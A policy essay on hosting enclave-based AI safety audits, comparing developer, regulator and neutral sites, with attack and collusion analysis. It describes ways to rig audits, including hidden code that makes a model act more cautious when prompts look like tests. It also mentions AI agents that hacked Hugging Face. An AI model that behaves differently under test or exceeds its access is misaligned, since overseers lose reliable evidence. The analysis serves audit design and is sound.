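The hardware was one virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor running TDX and a single H100. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute wrote prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

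Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps.

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any code for analyzing the answers. They agree to go ahead.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If they need to, the parties upload mock versions of the model or the prompts, so that each can write code that will work with the other's real material.
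5. Each party uploads its real material and code, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

The blacked-out code in the fifth step is the newest part of the design. Neither party wants to run a program it can't read, since the program might send that party's secrets out of the enclave. But a model's code consists largely of basic mathematical operations from public libraries, and the trade secret is how the developer arranges them. A tool called syft-restrict therefore checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can then tell that the hidden code can't send the prompts out, without learning how the model works.

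According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded its run, and it then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said the institute took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading developers but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind.

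Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a major engineering effort, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted." AVERI knew this and accepted it, but it meant that AVERI could neither read some of the code the host had written nor rely on the automatic check for it.

The operating system was a second weak point. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical copy. An auditor therefore has to trust Google's claim that the published system matches the source.

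The pilot also relied on Google's own service to verify the attestation, although Trask and colleagues recommend that each party verify for itself. The pilot may have been able to use an independent verification service from Intel instead. NCC Group's *Public Report*, on a security review that Google commissioned in spring 2025, describes a version of Google's system that works with Intel's service. Google has also opened more of its software for Apple's private AI service, for which Google Cloud says it engineered an open-source host stack (the software underneath the enclaves). So some of the pilot's weaknesses look fixable without moving the machine. Gemini's proprietary code is a harder problem, because Google has commercial reasons to keep it closed.

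Trask and colleagues do not say who launched the enclave, and their procedure allows either party to do it. If Google did, it held nearly every role except the auditor's. They also do not say how many prompts AVERI used, where the machine was, who could enter the room during the run, or whether the tested weights were the ones served to the public.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." That is too strong, because the machine was in Google's own data center and ran partly on code that AVERI could not inspect. The pilot supports the narrower claim that seeing the prompts would have taken deliberate effort and that there is no sign Google tried. This is still a real improvement on sending prompts through Google's online interface.

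### The 2024 trial with Anthropic

Two years earlier, OpenMined had tried the method at much lower stakes with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's confidential tests. OpenMined now says the trial missed the central milestone because neither side had anything real to lose.

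Agreeing on what to run took far longer than running it. With everyone on the same call, the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, review and approve the computation and get the result. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the test and delivering the answers. The 2026 team reached a similar conclusion, naming legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A host that already has contracts and staff in place can avoid some of this work, which modestly favors the developer.

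In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. The host was therefore separate from both parties. This was not true of the 2026 pilot, which protected real secrets but gave one party much more control.

Before researchers published the cheap physical attacks of 2025, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that nobody has to trust the enclave's cloud provider, so either party could host the enclave on its internal cloud, or a third party could host it. If they were right, nobody would have reason to object to developer hosting, but the developer would also have little reason to insist on it, since its weights would be equally safe elsewhere.

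They also warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could leak proprietary information about the model. An outside host would be well placed to collect that timing data, whereas a developer hosting its own model would learn only about that model. As models outgrow single servers, this risk becomes a better reason for hosting with the developer than the models' memory requirements.

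### Whether cheating would take two companies

The 2026 paper gives a more careful reason for trusting the host, which is that cheating would require the host and the chip maker to collude. An auditor who thinks this unlikely can trust the result. Trask and colleagues add that a cloud company that physically inspected the memory could not recover readable data. The TEE.fail attack weakens both points because it worked without Intel's help, against the same Intel technology that Google's audit used. A host with physical access and the right skills may therefore be able to cheat without the chip maker's help.

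In the pilot, a dishonest Google might not have needed a physical attack, because its own service signed the attestation and could in principle have signed a false one. NVIDIA's separate attestation would have shown that the GPU was genuine but not which program was running on the main processor, so the auditor depended on Google for that.

Trask and colleagues base trust on incentives, but an auditor testing Gemini on Google's cloud relies on the company whose product it is judging. The argument would be weaker still if the developer used its own accelerators, because one company would be both host and chip maker and would not need to collude with another.

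The collusion argument holds against a host that can use only software. An enclave in the developer's own data center also protects well against accidental leaks of the tests into training data, because physical attacks, such as attaching a probe to a server's memory, have to be deliberate.

### What the developer could do as host

A determined developer could read the tests if the machine were in its own building. How much this matters depends on the tests. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to replace any that leak. Isaac and colleagues suggest that double-blind evaluations will matter most for highly sensitive work, such as cybersecurity tests or tests by government bodies. A government's questions about weapons might contain information that it must not reveal at all, so it has the least reason to run those tests on a developer's premises.

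The developer could also falsify the result. In AVERI's evaluation, AVERI graded the answers itself, so the developer would have had to change the answers rather than the score, either by tampering with the running enclave or by forging an attestation and running something else. An easier way is to submit code that the auditor can't inspect, which could make the model more cautious whenever the prompts looked like a test. A developer could do this wherever the enclave was hosted, but the code would be harder to catch if the developer also controlled the machine and the verification.

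Hosting the hardware gives the developer little extra power to stop the audit, because the developer can already stop it by withholding the key to its weights, wherever the hardware is.

Hosting the audit in the developer's data center gives outsiders very little added chance of stealing the weights. The auditor never touches the machine and receives only what the agreed code releases. A few hundred answers reveal much less about a model than the answers its customers receive every day. The risk grows when an audit examines the model's internal activity, because that data reveals more about how the model works, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. Because the weights stay where they were, a burglar or a corrupt technician would face the same defenses as before the audit.

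The arrangement thus protects the developer's secrets much better than the auditor's. This is defensible if stolen weights would do far more damage than leaked questions or a false score. It is harder to defend when the score decides whether the developer may release the model, since a false pass could put a dangerous model on the market.

### Law, reputation and outside staff

Supporters of developer hosting can reply that a company able to cheat still has strong reasons not to. Google, for example, has the same commercial reason not to cheat in an audit as it has not to cheat its ordinary cloud customers, because losing those customers' trust would hurt it far more than a bad safety score. This deterrent is weaker for a developer without a cloud business.

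The law is beginning to give developers another reason not to rig audits. MINT Research reports that from January 1, 2028, an Illinois statute will require developers of leading models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. A company that rigged a legally required audit would presumably face legal penalties as well as embarrassment. But penalties deter only if someone might discover the offense, and a physical attack on an enclave may leave no trace.

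Concern for their reputation has not stopped developers from gaming tests in milder ways. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one company tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta and places the tests in the months before it released Llama 4. This is much less serious than tampering with a server, but it suggests that competition can outweigh the risk of bad publicity when the conduct falls short of outright fraud.

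Outside staff working on site could make cheating riskier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

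Embedded evaluators would make a cover-up harder because they can talk to engineers, read internal records and notice when a public score doesn't match what the staff say about a model. They may also get the deep access that outsiders lack. Trask and colleagues observe that evaluators employed by a developer are among the few who can use its weights directly. But if embedded evaluators run their prompts on the developer's ordinary systems, the developer can see the tests.

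How much auditors can find out also depends on the terms of their access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure such access produces useful results. For example, in an investigation that METR published in August 2026, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying an incident in which the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But they did not investigate how the behavior arose during training, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded it.

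An enclave-based audit would raise the same problem with the hardware. Evaluators who study models and company records have little reason to visit a data center, and even employees usually cannot enter one. Evaluators might learn of a plan to attack an enclave by reading internal messages, but they would not see a technician fit a circuit board under a memory module. To deter that attack, embedded staff would need the developer's permission to inspect the server and watch it during the audit, as well as the training to recognize tampering.

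## The case for hosting in the regulator's facility

If the regulator owns the server and the building, the developer's technicians have no physical access to the machine. The auditor doesn't have to worry that one of them fitted a circuit board under a memory module, and can inspect the hardware without the audited company's permission. The developer still sends encrypted weights, checks the attestation and releases the key. The tests stay on the regulator's premises.

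In exchange, the developer has to leave a copy of its model in a building it doesn't control. A government host may have more time, better laboratories and stronger reasons to want the model than any cloud company.

### What the regulator gains

The best argument for hosting in the regulator's facility is that some tests are classified. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 told US security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains that a model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. These tests could reveal which weaknesses officials worry about, and perhaps which ones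 they know how to exploit. The government already has secure sites where it could run them, but to use a developer's data center it would have to turn part of the building into one.

A regulator with its own machine can also repeat a test without asking for access to someone else's facility. Repetition matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get dangerous instructions the next time. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. After an accident, investigators may also want to rerun an old test on the exact version involved. They would still need the key, which the developer can withhold, but they would not have to negotiate another visit.

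The political argument for hosting in the regulator's facility is independence. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition objects that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow. The coalition asks for mandatory audits by independent parties, though not for any particular host. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed framework for testing before release, suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government could assess models faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from scratch.

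The institute also warns that mandatory testing depends on the testing agency's capacity. Under the framework it reviewed, a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline. A regulator that hosts audits also has to buy the servers, keep them running and learn to operate software written for someone else's data center.

Hosting the hardware doesn't protect the regulator from the developer's software either. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for running private models on customers' machines, and it lists "a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider" among the threats the design doesn't cover. The guest image is the operating system and programs that start inside the confidential virtual machine. A regulator therefore still has to inspect or restrict the developer's code. But it can disconnect the server from outside networks, so that code that copied the tests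 couldn't send them anywhere.

### The developer's objection

To a developer, hosting in the regulator's facility looks much like the situation that chip makers exclude from their threat models, because the regulator has the machine for months and can practice on identical servers first. University groups have extracted keys from enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government laboratory could afford to open the chip's package or study its power use. It would also have no reason to publish a successful method, so the lack of published physical attacks on data-center GPUs is less reassuring when the host is a state.

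The US executive order makes the concern about intelligence agencies practical. Liu reports that under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the NSA, which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, also hosted the hardware, the developer would be entrusting its weights to one of the organizations best equipped to extract them.

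The host can also keep the encrypted files after the audit. They are useless without the key, but the host could record the message that delivered the key and decrypt it later if someone finds a weakness in its encryption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. How much this matters depends on how quickly a model goes out of date. A two-year-old model may be worth little to a competitor, but its weights could still help someone attack systems that use it.

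### What an output limit can and cannot stop

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend isolating the enclave's network and restricting its bandwidth, so that even an attacker who gets in would find it hard to remove large amounts of data unnoticed.

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the enclave releases at most 1 megabyte per audit, anyone smuggling the weights out through the results would need a million audits. At one audit a day, that would take more than 2,700 years. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter would cut this to about 1,370 years.

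The calculation is sound for an outsider who receives only the results. It doesn't apply to a host that reads the machine's memory, because the host doesn't use the output channel and already has the encrypted file, so it needs only the key.

A typical key is 32 bytes (256 bits), so a 1-megabyte report could hold 31,250 copies of it. If a flaw in the approved software let the test code read the key, the host could get the whole model from one audit without a physical attack. The limit therefore has to cover what the output may contain as well as its size. If the enclave releases only a percentage score with one decimal place, there are 1,001 possible scores, so each carries about 10 bits of information and leaking the key would take at least 26 audits. If the developer encrypts the weights with a new key for every audit, the host can't combine the fragments into a usable key.

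These measures can make the results safe to share with almost anyone, which is useful wherever the audit runs. But the developer still has to rely on the chip to withstand attacks by whoever hosts it.

### What a government could do with a copy

A government with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring, terms of use or ability to cut off access. It could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and use it for hacking or surveillance. It could also study the weights for ways to manipulate the developer's other customers, who use the same model. Or it could pass the copy to a favored company, which would get for free a model that its competitor had spent a fortune developing.

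Governments can already buy access to these models, but one might still steal a copy if it disagreed with the developer over terms. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic that began in February 2026, involving a contract for AI services on classified systems. The administration has been trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A department with its own copy wouldn't have to negotiate with the developer over how to use the model.

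The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, worries more broadly that one branch of government is gaining too much control over AI. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. The think tank argues that these steps amount to a licensing requirement, despite the executive order's statement that it creates none, and that a president could use the process to help one party or company and punish another. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

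These events show that a government can be a regulator, a customer and an opponent of the same developer within a few months. A cloud company hosting an audit would rarely have such mixed motives. The events don't show that the US government has tried to steal a model.

### Foreign regulators

The objection is stronger when the regulator is foreign. A US developer can take its own government to court, lobby Congress and talk to American newspapers. It has fewer ways to find out what happens inside another country's secure facility, and that country's intelligence service may regard an American model as a legitimate target. The US government might object too. The export controls of June 2026 suggest that it could restrict even the shipment of encrypted weights, though nobody seems to have tested this.

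Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's site, partly because they reduce the risk of theft, but expect states to see foreign inspectors as an intrusion and to fear espionage. They point out that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Either the inspectors or the model weights would have to cross a border, and each government would prefer the other to take the risk.

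If one country can demand a copy of a developer's model, others can too. Suppose, for illustration, that ten regulators each host the model and each site has a 1 percent chance of losing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses it that year is nearly 10 percent. The risk grows with every copy, and the least secure regulator may account for most of it.

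### How a regulator could fabricate a finding

A regulator with a copied attestation key could forge a failing score, but a regulator that writes the tests has easier ways to fail a model. It can choose questions that nearly every model would get wrong, grade the answers harshly, or set the pass mark after seeing the score.

The attestation would be genuine in all these cases. It ties the score to the hash of the tests, which proves that nobody swapped the tests after the parties agreed on them, but not that the tests were reasonable. If the tests are classified, the developer cannot read them to show that they were unfair. So the regulator's power over the result comes mostly from writing and grading secret tests, wherever they run, while its power to steal the weights depends much more on who hosts the hardware.

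Officials might also want to pass a dangerous model made by a politically favored company. The developer would have no reason to complain, and outsiders couldn't check a classified test. Liu objects to letting one official both set the standard and apply it, because nobody outside has the position or expertise to catch a mistake. If that official's agency also ran the machine, it would face even fewer checks.

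A government determined to block a model may not need a false test result, as the export controls show. But a finding that the model failed an official safety test would probably be easier to defend in court and in public than an unexplained order.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of regulator hosting can reply that a government is made up of separate agencies with different interests. A civilian testing agency has little use for stolen weights, and a law could bar it from sharing them with the military or intelligence services. The three main US bills of late 2026 would all place their new regulator in the Commerce Department.

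Formal separation may not last, however. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at Commerce's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), describes the center as an independent division of the department. Informal reporting is much less serious than handing over weights, but the request suggests that an agency's independence can weaken without a change in the law.

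Liu proposes a different separation, in which federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the tests and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Liu also counts their existing relationships with the agencies that write the tests as an advantage, but a developer worried about those agencies would probably see the relationships as a reason for concern.

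Legal liability is another safeguard. Tlaie and Farrell recommend confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, rules against conflicts of interest, and training auditors to handle sensitive material, as long as these measures don't weaken whistleblower protections. In the United States, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, classed unauthorized access to a model's weights as a "critical safety incident", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *The Frontier Act*. Penalties would deter a contractor or a careless official, but would do less to deter a secret operation approved at the top of government, because the government would hold any evidence.

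Security standards could reduce the risk from everyone except the host government. A report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research institute, sorts attackers into five classes and matches each to a security level, to help developers and policymakers discuss threats and defenses in the same terms. Tlaie and Farrell apply these classes to evaluations.

| Class | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hobby hackers and untargeted attacks |
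| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal organizations and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | State campaigns with the greatest resources |

Tlaie and Farrell put a state that breaks into an evaluator's systems to steal weights in the fifth class. A regulator could promise to match the security level of the developer's own data center, so that its copy of the weights would be no easier to steal than the developer's. Some governments might well do better than the companies, since they have long experience of guarding military secrets. But these standards, like a data center's guards, don't restrain the host itself.

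A more skeptical reply is that the developer's own government can obtain the weights anyway, by passing a law demanding them or having its agencies break into the developer's data center. Hosting the hardware would then only make the weights more convenient to obtain. This is a good reply to the claim that developer hosting keeps the weights safe from the state. However, a legal demand leaves a record and can be challenged by the company, and a break-in is much more likely to be discovered than an attack on a machine in the government's own laboratory.

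### Encrypted weights on other people's hardware

Some developers already let customers host their models. In three published designs, the model's owner keeps some control over a model hosted elsewhere by releasing it only to an enclave that passes the owner's checks. None of these designs shows that the weights would be safe from a host with a well-equipped laboratory.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security published an early demonstration of how a model's owner can control it on someone else's machines. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" that owns a model and a "borrower" that wants to run it on its own machines. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains that the custodian sends the model only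 after checking the enclave's attestation, much as a developer would in an audit. The custodian keeps control afterwards because the enclave checks with the custodian's server before answering each query to confirm that the user has queries left. If the custodian turns off the server, the enclave stops answering.

The model was COVIDNet, a small medical network, running on an Intel processor with SGX. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the demonstration was too slow for general use and that some hardware attacks still needed a remedy. Mithril assumed in its description that nobody can extract the key from the enclave, but the WireTap attack has since recovered an attestation key from an SGX server. The institute suggested that the United States could use the method to lease advanced models to allied countries. An ally could then use its own laboratories to carry out the same attack.

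NVIDIA's current reference design is closer to what a large audit would need. The model provider supplies encrypted weights and decides which software may open them. A separate key-release authority checks the attestation and applies the provider's policy. The customer controls what data goes in and where the answers go, and a platform operator runs the machines. NVIDIA says the operator should never have the unencrypted weights or their key, but trusts it to launch the service correctly and keep it available. In a regulator-hosted audit, the regulator would be both customer and operator. The provider's policy could still control key release but couldn't detect physical attacks, which are outside the design's scope.

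The newest design is the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique saying that the manifest "protects the model from the customer." The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. A key broker checks the enclave's attestation against those conditions before releasing the key.

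In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique adds that both the model's builder and its custodian sign the policy. The custodian holds the weights on the builder's behalf and runs the key-release service. A developer facing an audit should examine the custodian's role first. If the regulator were the custodian, it would hold both the machine and the service that decides when to release the key, so a developer would want to run that service itself.

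The standard also requires the enclave to renew its authorization at set intervals, or else stop and erase the key. A regulator could then repeat tests for, say, a month without a new agreement, and the developer would have an end date. However, renewal needs an outside connection, which a facility running classified tests may forbid. The 2023 design would be even harder to use there, because it contacts the developer before every query and so reveals when the tests run and how many there are.

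Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE tried the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, so passing its 91 checks shows only that the software's logic works. OPAQUE also acknowledges that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has copied the signing key out of the hardware.

| Design | Who has the machine | What the model's owner controls | How it treats physical attacks |
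|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril and Future of Life Institute, 2023 | The borrower | Delivery of the model, number of queries, off-switch | Assumes nobody can extract the enclave's key |
| NVIDIA's reference design | The customer or its operator | Approved software and the policy for key release | Leaves them out |
| Weight Custody Manifest, 2026 | The customer | Jointly signed conditions and renewals | Cannot detect a copied attestation key |

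Testing so far provides little evidence about hostile hosts. OPAQUE used AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and Mithril's instructions also use Microsoft's cloud. In these setups, a cloud company's guards keep the supposedly untrusted customer away from the machines.

A developer has reasons besides revenue to accept a customer such as a bank as host but not a regulator. It chooses its customers and can decline to supply them with its newest model. A bank is unlikely to have a laboratory for attacking chips. A small civilian regulator may not have one either, so how a regulator compares with a bank depends on which government is asking and which of its agencies would run the site.

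### What the law lets regulators demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole European market. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) or other suitable technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

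Article 92 doesn't mention weights or specify whose machines the model must run on, so the Commission could argue that an enclave in its own building is a suitable technical means. A developer could reply that an API, or an enclave in the developer's own data center, gives the Commission what it needs.

The current US arrangement is officially voluntary and mostly secret. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework specifies where the tests take place.

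A 2025 Senate bill went furthest toward giving the government model weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model if they did not comply. The material would go to an evaluation program in the Energy Department, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* from MIRI, a research institute that warns of extreme risks from AI and supports the bill. The power to demand the weights themselves would be much broader than the power to run encrypted weights in an enclave, and an agency with the broader power would hardly need an enclave to protect the developer's secrets.

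The proposals of late 2026 take other approaches, and none of them is law.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

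Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would have government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. Embedding officials in the companies suggests hosting with the developer, but they could still send a model to a government machine for classified tests. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but doesn't mention hardware.

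The other two bills would move the testing out of government. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license and supervise the verification organizations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). That would separate the tester from the state more clearly than a division between government agencies, but a license to test a model doesn't determine whose building the model runs in. Unless lawmakers decide this, the regulator and the developer will have to negotiate it, and a developer can offer access on its own premises and say it has complied.

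## The case for a neutral third-party site

A developer or regulator that hosts the machine may have a motive to attack it. Staff at a neutral site could also tamper with the hardware, for example by fitting a circuit board under a memory module, but they gain nothing from the audit's result, and the parties that would gain have no access to the room. Cheating would require a host that had its own reasons to cheat or that someone had persuaded to help.

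The idea comes from escrow, in which a buyer and a seller who distrust each other leave the money and the deeds with a third party until both have done what they agreed to do. An evaluation escrow body would own a closely guarded cluster of computers. The developer would send the body the model, and the auditor would send the tests. The body would then run the tests, report the score and delete everything. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, does something similar with little security. Contestants submit a model and get back its score on data they never see.

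*TRUCE* (2024), a design for private benchmarks, describes two versions of third-party hosting. In the simpler one, the third party runs the model on the tests with both unencrypted, and both sides rely on its honesty. In the other, the third party provides an enclave, and each side encrypts its material so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

The enclave also helps with deletion. An ordinary escrow body can sign a contract with heavy penalties for keeping a copy of the weights, but it can't easily prove that it kept none. If the weights arrive encrypted and the enclave erases the key when it shuts down, a copy left on the host's disks is useless, provided nobody attacked the enclave while it ran.

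Some tests don't need a host. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes evaluating models in the open, out of concern that compulsory testing behind closed doors might stifle development and erode trust. Its benchmark contains public questions and only a hash of each correct answer, so people can check an answer but can't read it in advance. This doesn't suit an auditor who needs to keep the questions secret.

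A leading model runs on its developer's own elaborate systems and may be hard to move, but this objection to escrow is weaker than it was. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces that customers in regulated industries can now run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centers, using a product called AWS AI Factories. An escrow body could in principle become such a customer. Nobody seems to have set up an escrow body for leading models yet, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

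### Who could run the site

| Candidate | Who would pay | Who would appoint the staff | Whose courts and police have power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Whoever rents the machine | The company | Those of the country where the machine stands and of the company's home country |
| Nonprofit or university | Donors, research grants or fees | Its own board or administration | Those of its own country |
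| Jointly funded body | Developers and governments, through a levy or fixed fees | A board with members from both sides | Those of the country where it stands |
| International organization | Member states | The organization, often from members' nominees | Those of the host country, as far as a treaty allows |
| Third country | Its government, or the parties by agreement | Its government | Its own |

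A commercial cloud could start soonest because it already has guards, machines and trained staff. The parties to OpenMined's 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud. Smaller companies also rent out enclaves. Tinfoil (2026), whose platform Pour Demain used, describes an enclave as a "clean room" that the auditor leaves with only the agreed results. A small company is less likely than a large cloud provider to own part of a developer, but it could depend on one large customer for much of its income.

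A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still depends on funders. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with years of support, and lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders. OpenMined wrote the software for the Gemini pilot but did not host the pilot, and nothing suggests that its funders influenced the outcome. Still, a developer's rivals might object if OpenMined also ran the hardware. A university would face similar questions about its grants, and most campuses are harder to guard than a data center.

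A host that developers pay per audit, and can replace, has a reason to please them. A jointly funded body could avoid this incentive by charging every developer a fixed annual fee, whatever the audit results. Each side could instead try to influence the body through its board, by appointing sympathetic staff or blocking the other's candidates.

An international organization offers the best protection from local police, since many such organizations have agreements that keep the host country's officers off their premises. But its staff would still have home countries, and intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to recruit them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who keep watch on each other. A third country's government could promise neutrality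 more quickly than states could negotiate a treaty, but its intelligence service might want the model's weights, and its larger allies could pressure it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers testing in a data center that both sides trust. It warns that the parties may struggle to confirm that they are testing the right model there. Testing at a neutral site therefore still requires comparing the tested model's hash with that of the model the public uses.

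### How neutral the large clouds are

The companies best equipped to host an audit also own stakes in the AI developers being audited. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon will own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after its stock-market listing, and Google will own 13.7 percent. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.8 percent if converted into shares. Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, is one of seven suppliers that have agreed to buy a combined $26 billion more of Anthropic's stock.

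The supply contracts are just as large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS through April 2036. Sales of Claude through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Amazon would therefore lose in three ways if an audit stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. Its stake in Anthropic would fall in value, Anthropic might need fewer of its computers, and it would have one less product to sell. If Anthropic's market value fell by $10 billion, for example, Amazon's 14.7 percent stake would lose about $1.5 billion. The new shares carry no vote, which limits Amazon's say in how Anthropic runs its business but doesn't reduce these potential losses.

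Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it has little reason to steal Anthropic's weights, and Anthropic might reasonably feel safer with Amazon as the host than with a stranger. The auditor has more to worry about, because Amazon would profit if the model passed. If the model belonged to an Anthropic competitor such as OpenAI, Amazon would instead profit if it failed, and would have more reason to steal the weights.

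None of this makes fraud likely, since a large cloud company has the same commercial reasons not to cheat as Google has when it hosts its own model. But those reasons don't remove the company's conflict of interest, so it is useful as a separate host but not a disinterested one. The parties could reduce the problem by choosing a cloud company with no stake in the developer or its main rivals, although there may soon be none among the largest.

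### Who would have to cooperate to cheat

The table below shows what each party, and each pair working together, could do at a neutral site. It assumes that the developer and the auditor each check the attestation themselves and can read all the code, that the enclave releases only a score, and that the host is skilled enough to carry out a physical attack like those of 2025.

| Who acts | Tampering | Extraction | Denial |
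|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes, with a physical attack | Weights and tests, with a physical attack | Yes |
| Developer | Only by submitting a different model from the one it sells | No | Yes, by withholding the key |
| Auditor | Only by choosing or grading the tests unfairly | No | Yes, by withholding the tests |
| Chip maker | Only if it can redirect the parties' messages | Weights and tests, on the same condition | Yes, by revoking the chip's certificate |
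| Host and developer | Yes, with a physical attack | Tests | Yes |
| Host and auditor | Yes, with a physical attack | Weights | Yes |
| Host and chip maker | Yes, without a physical attack | Weights and tests | Yes |
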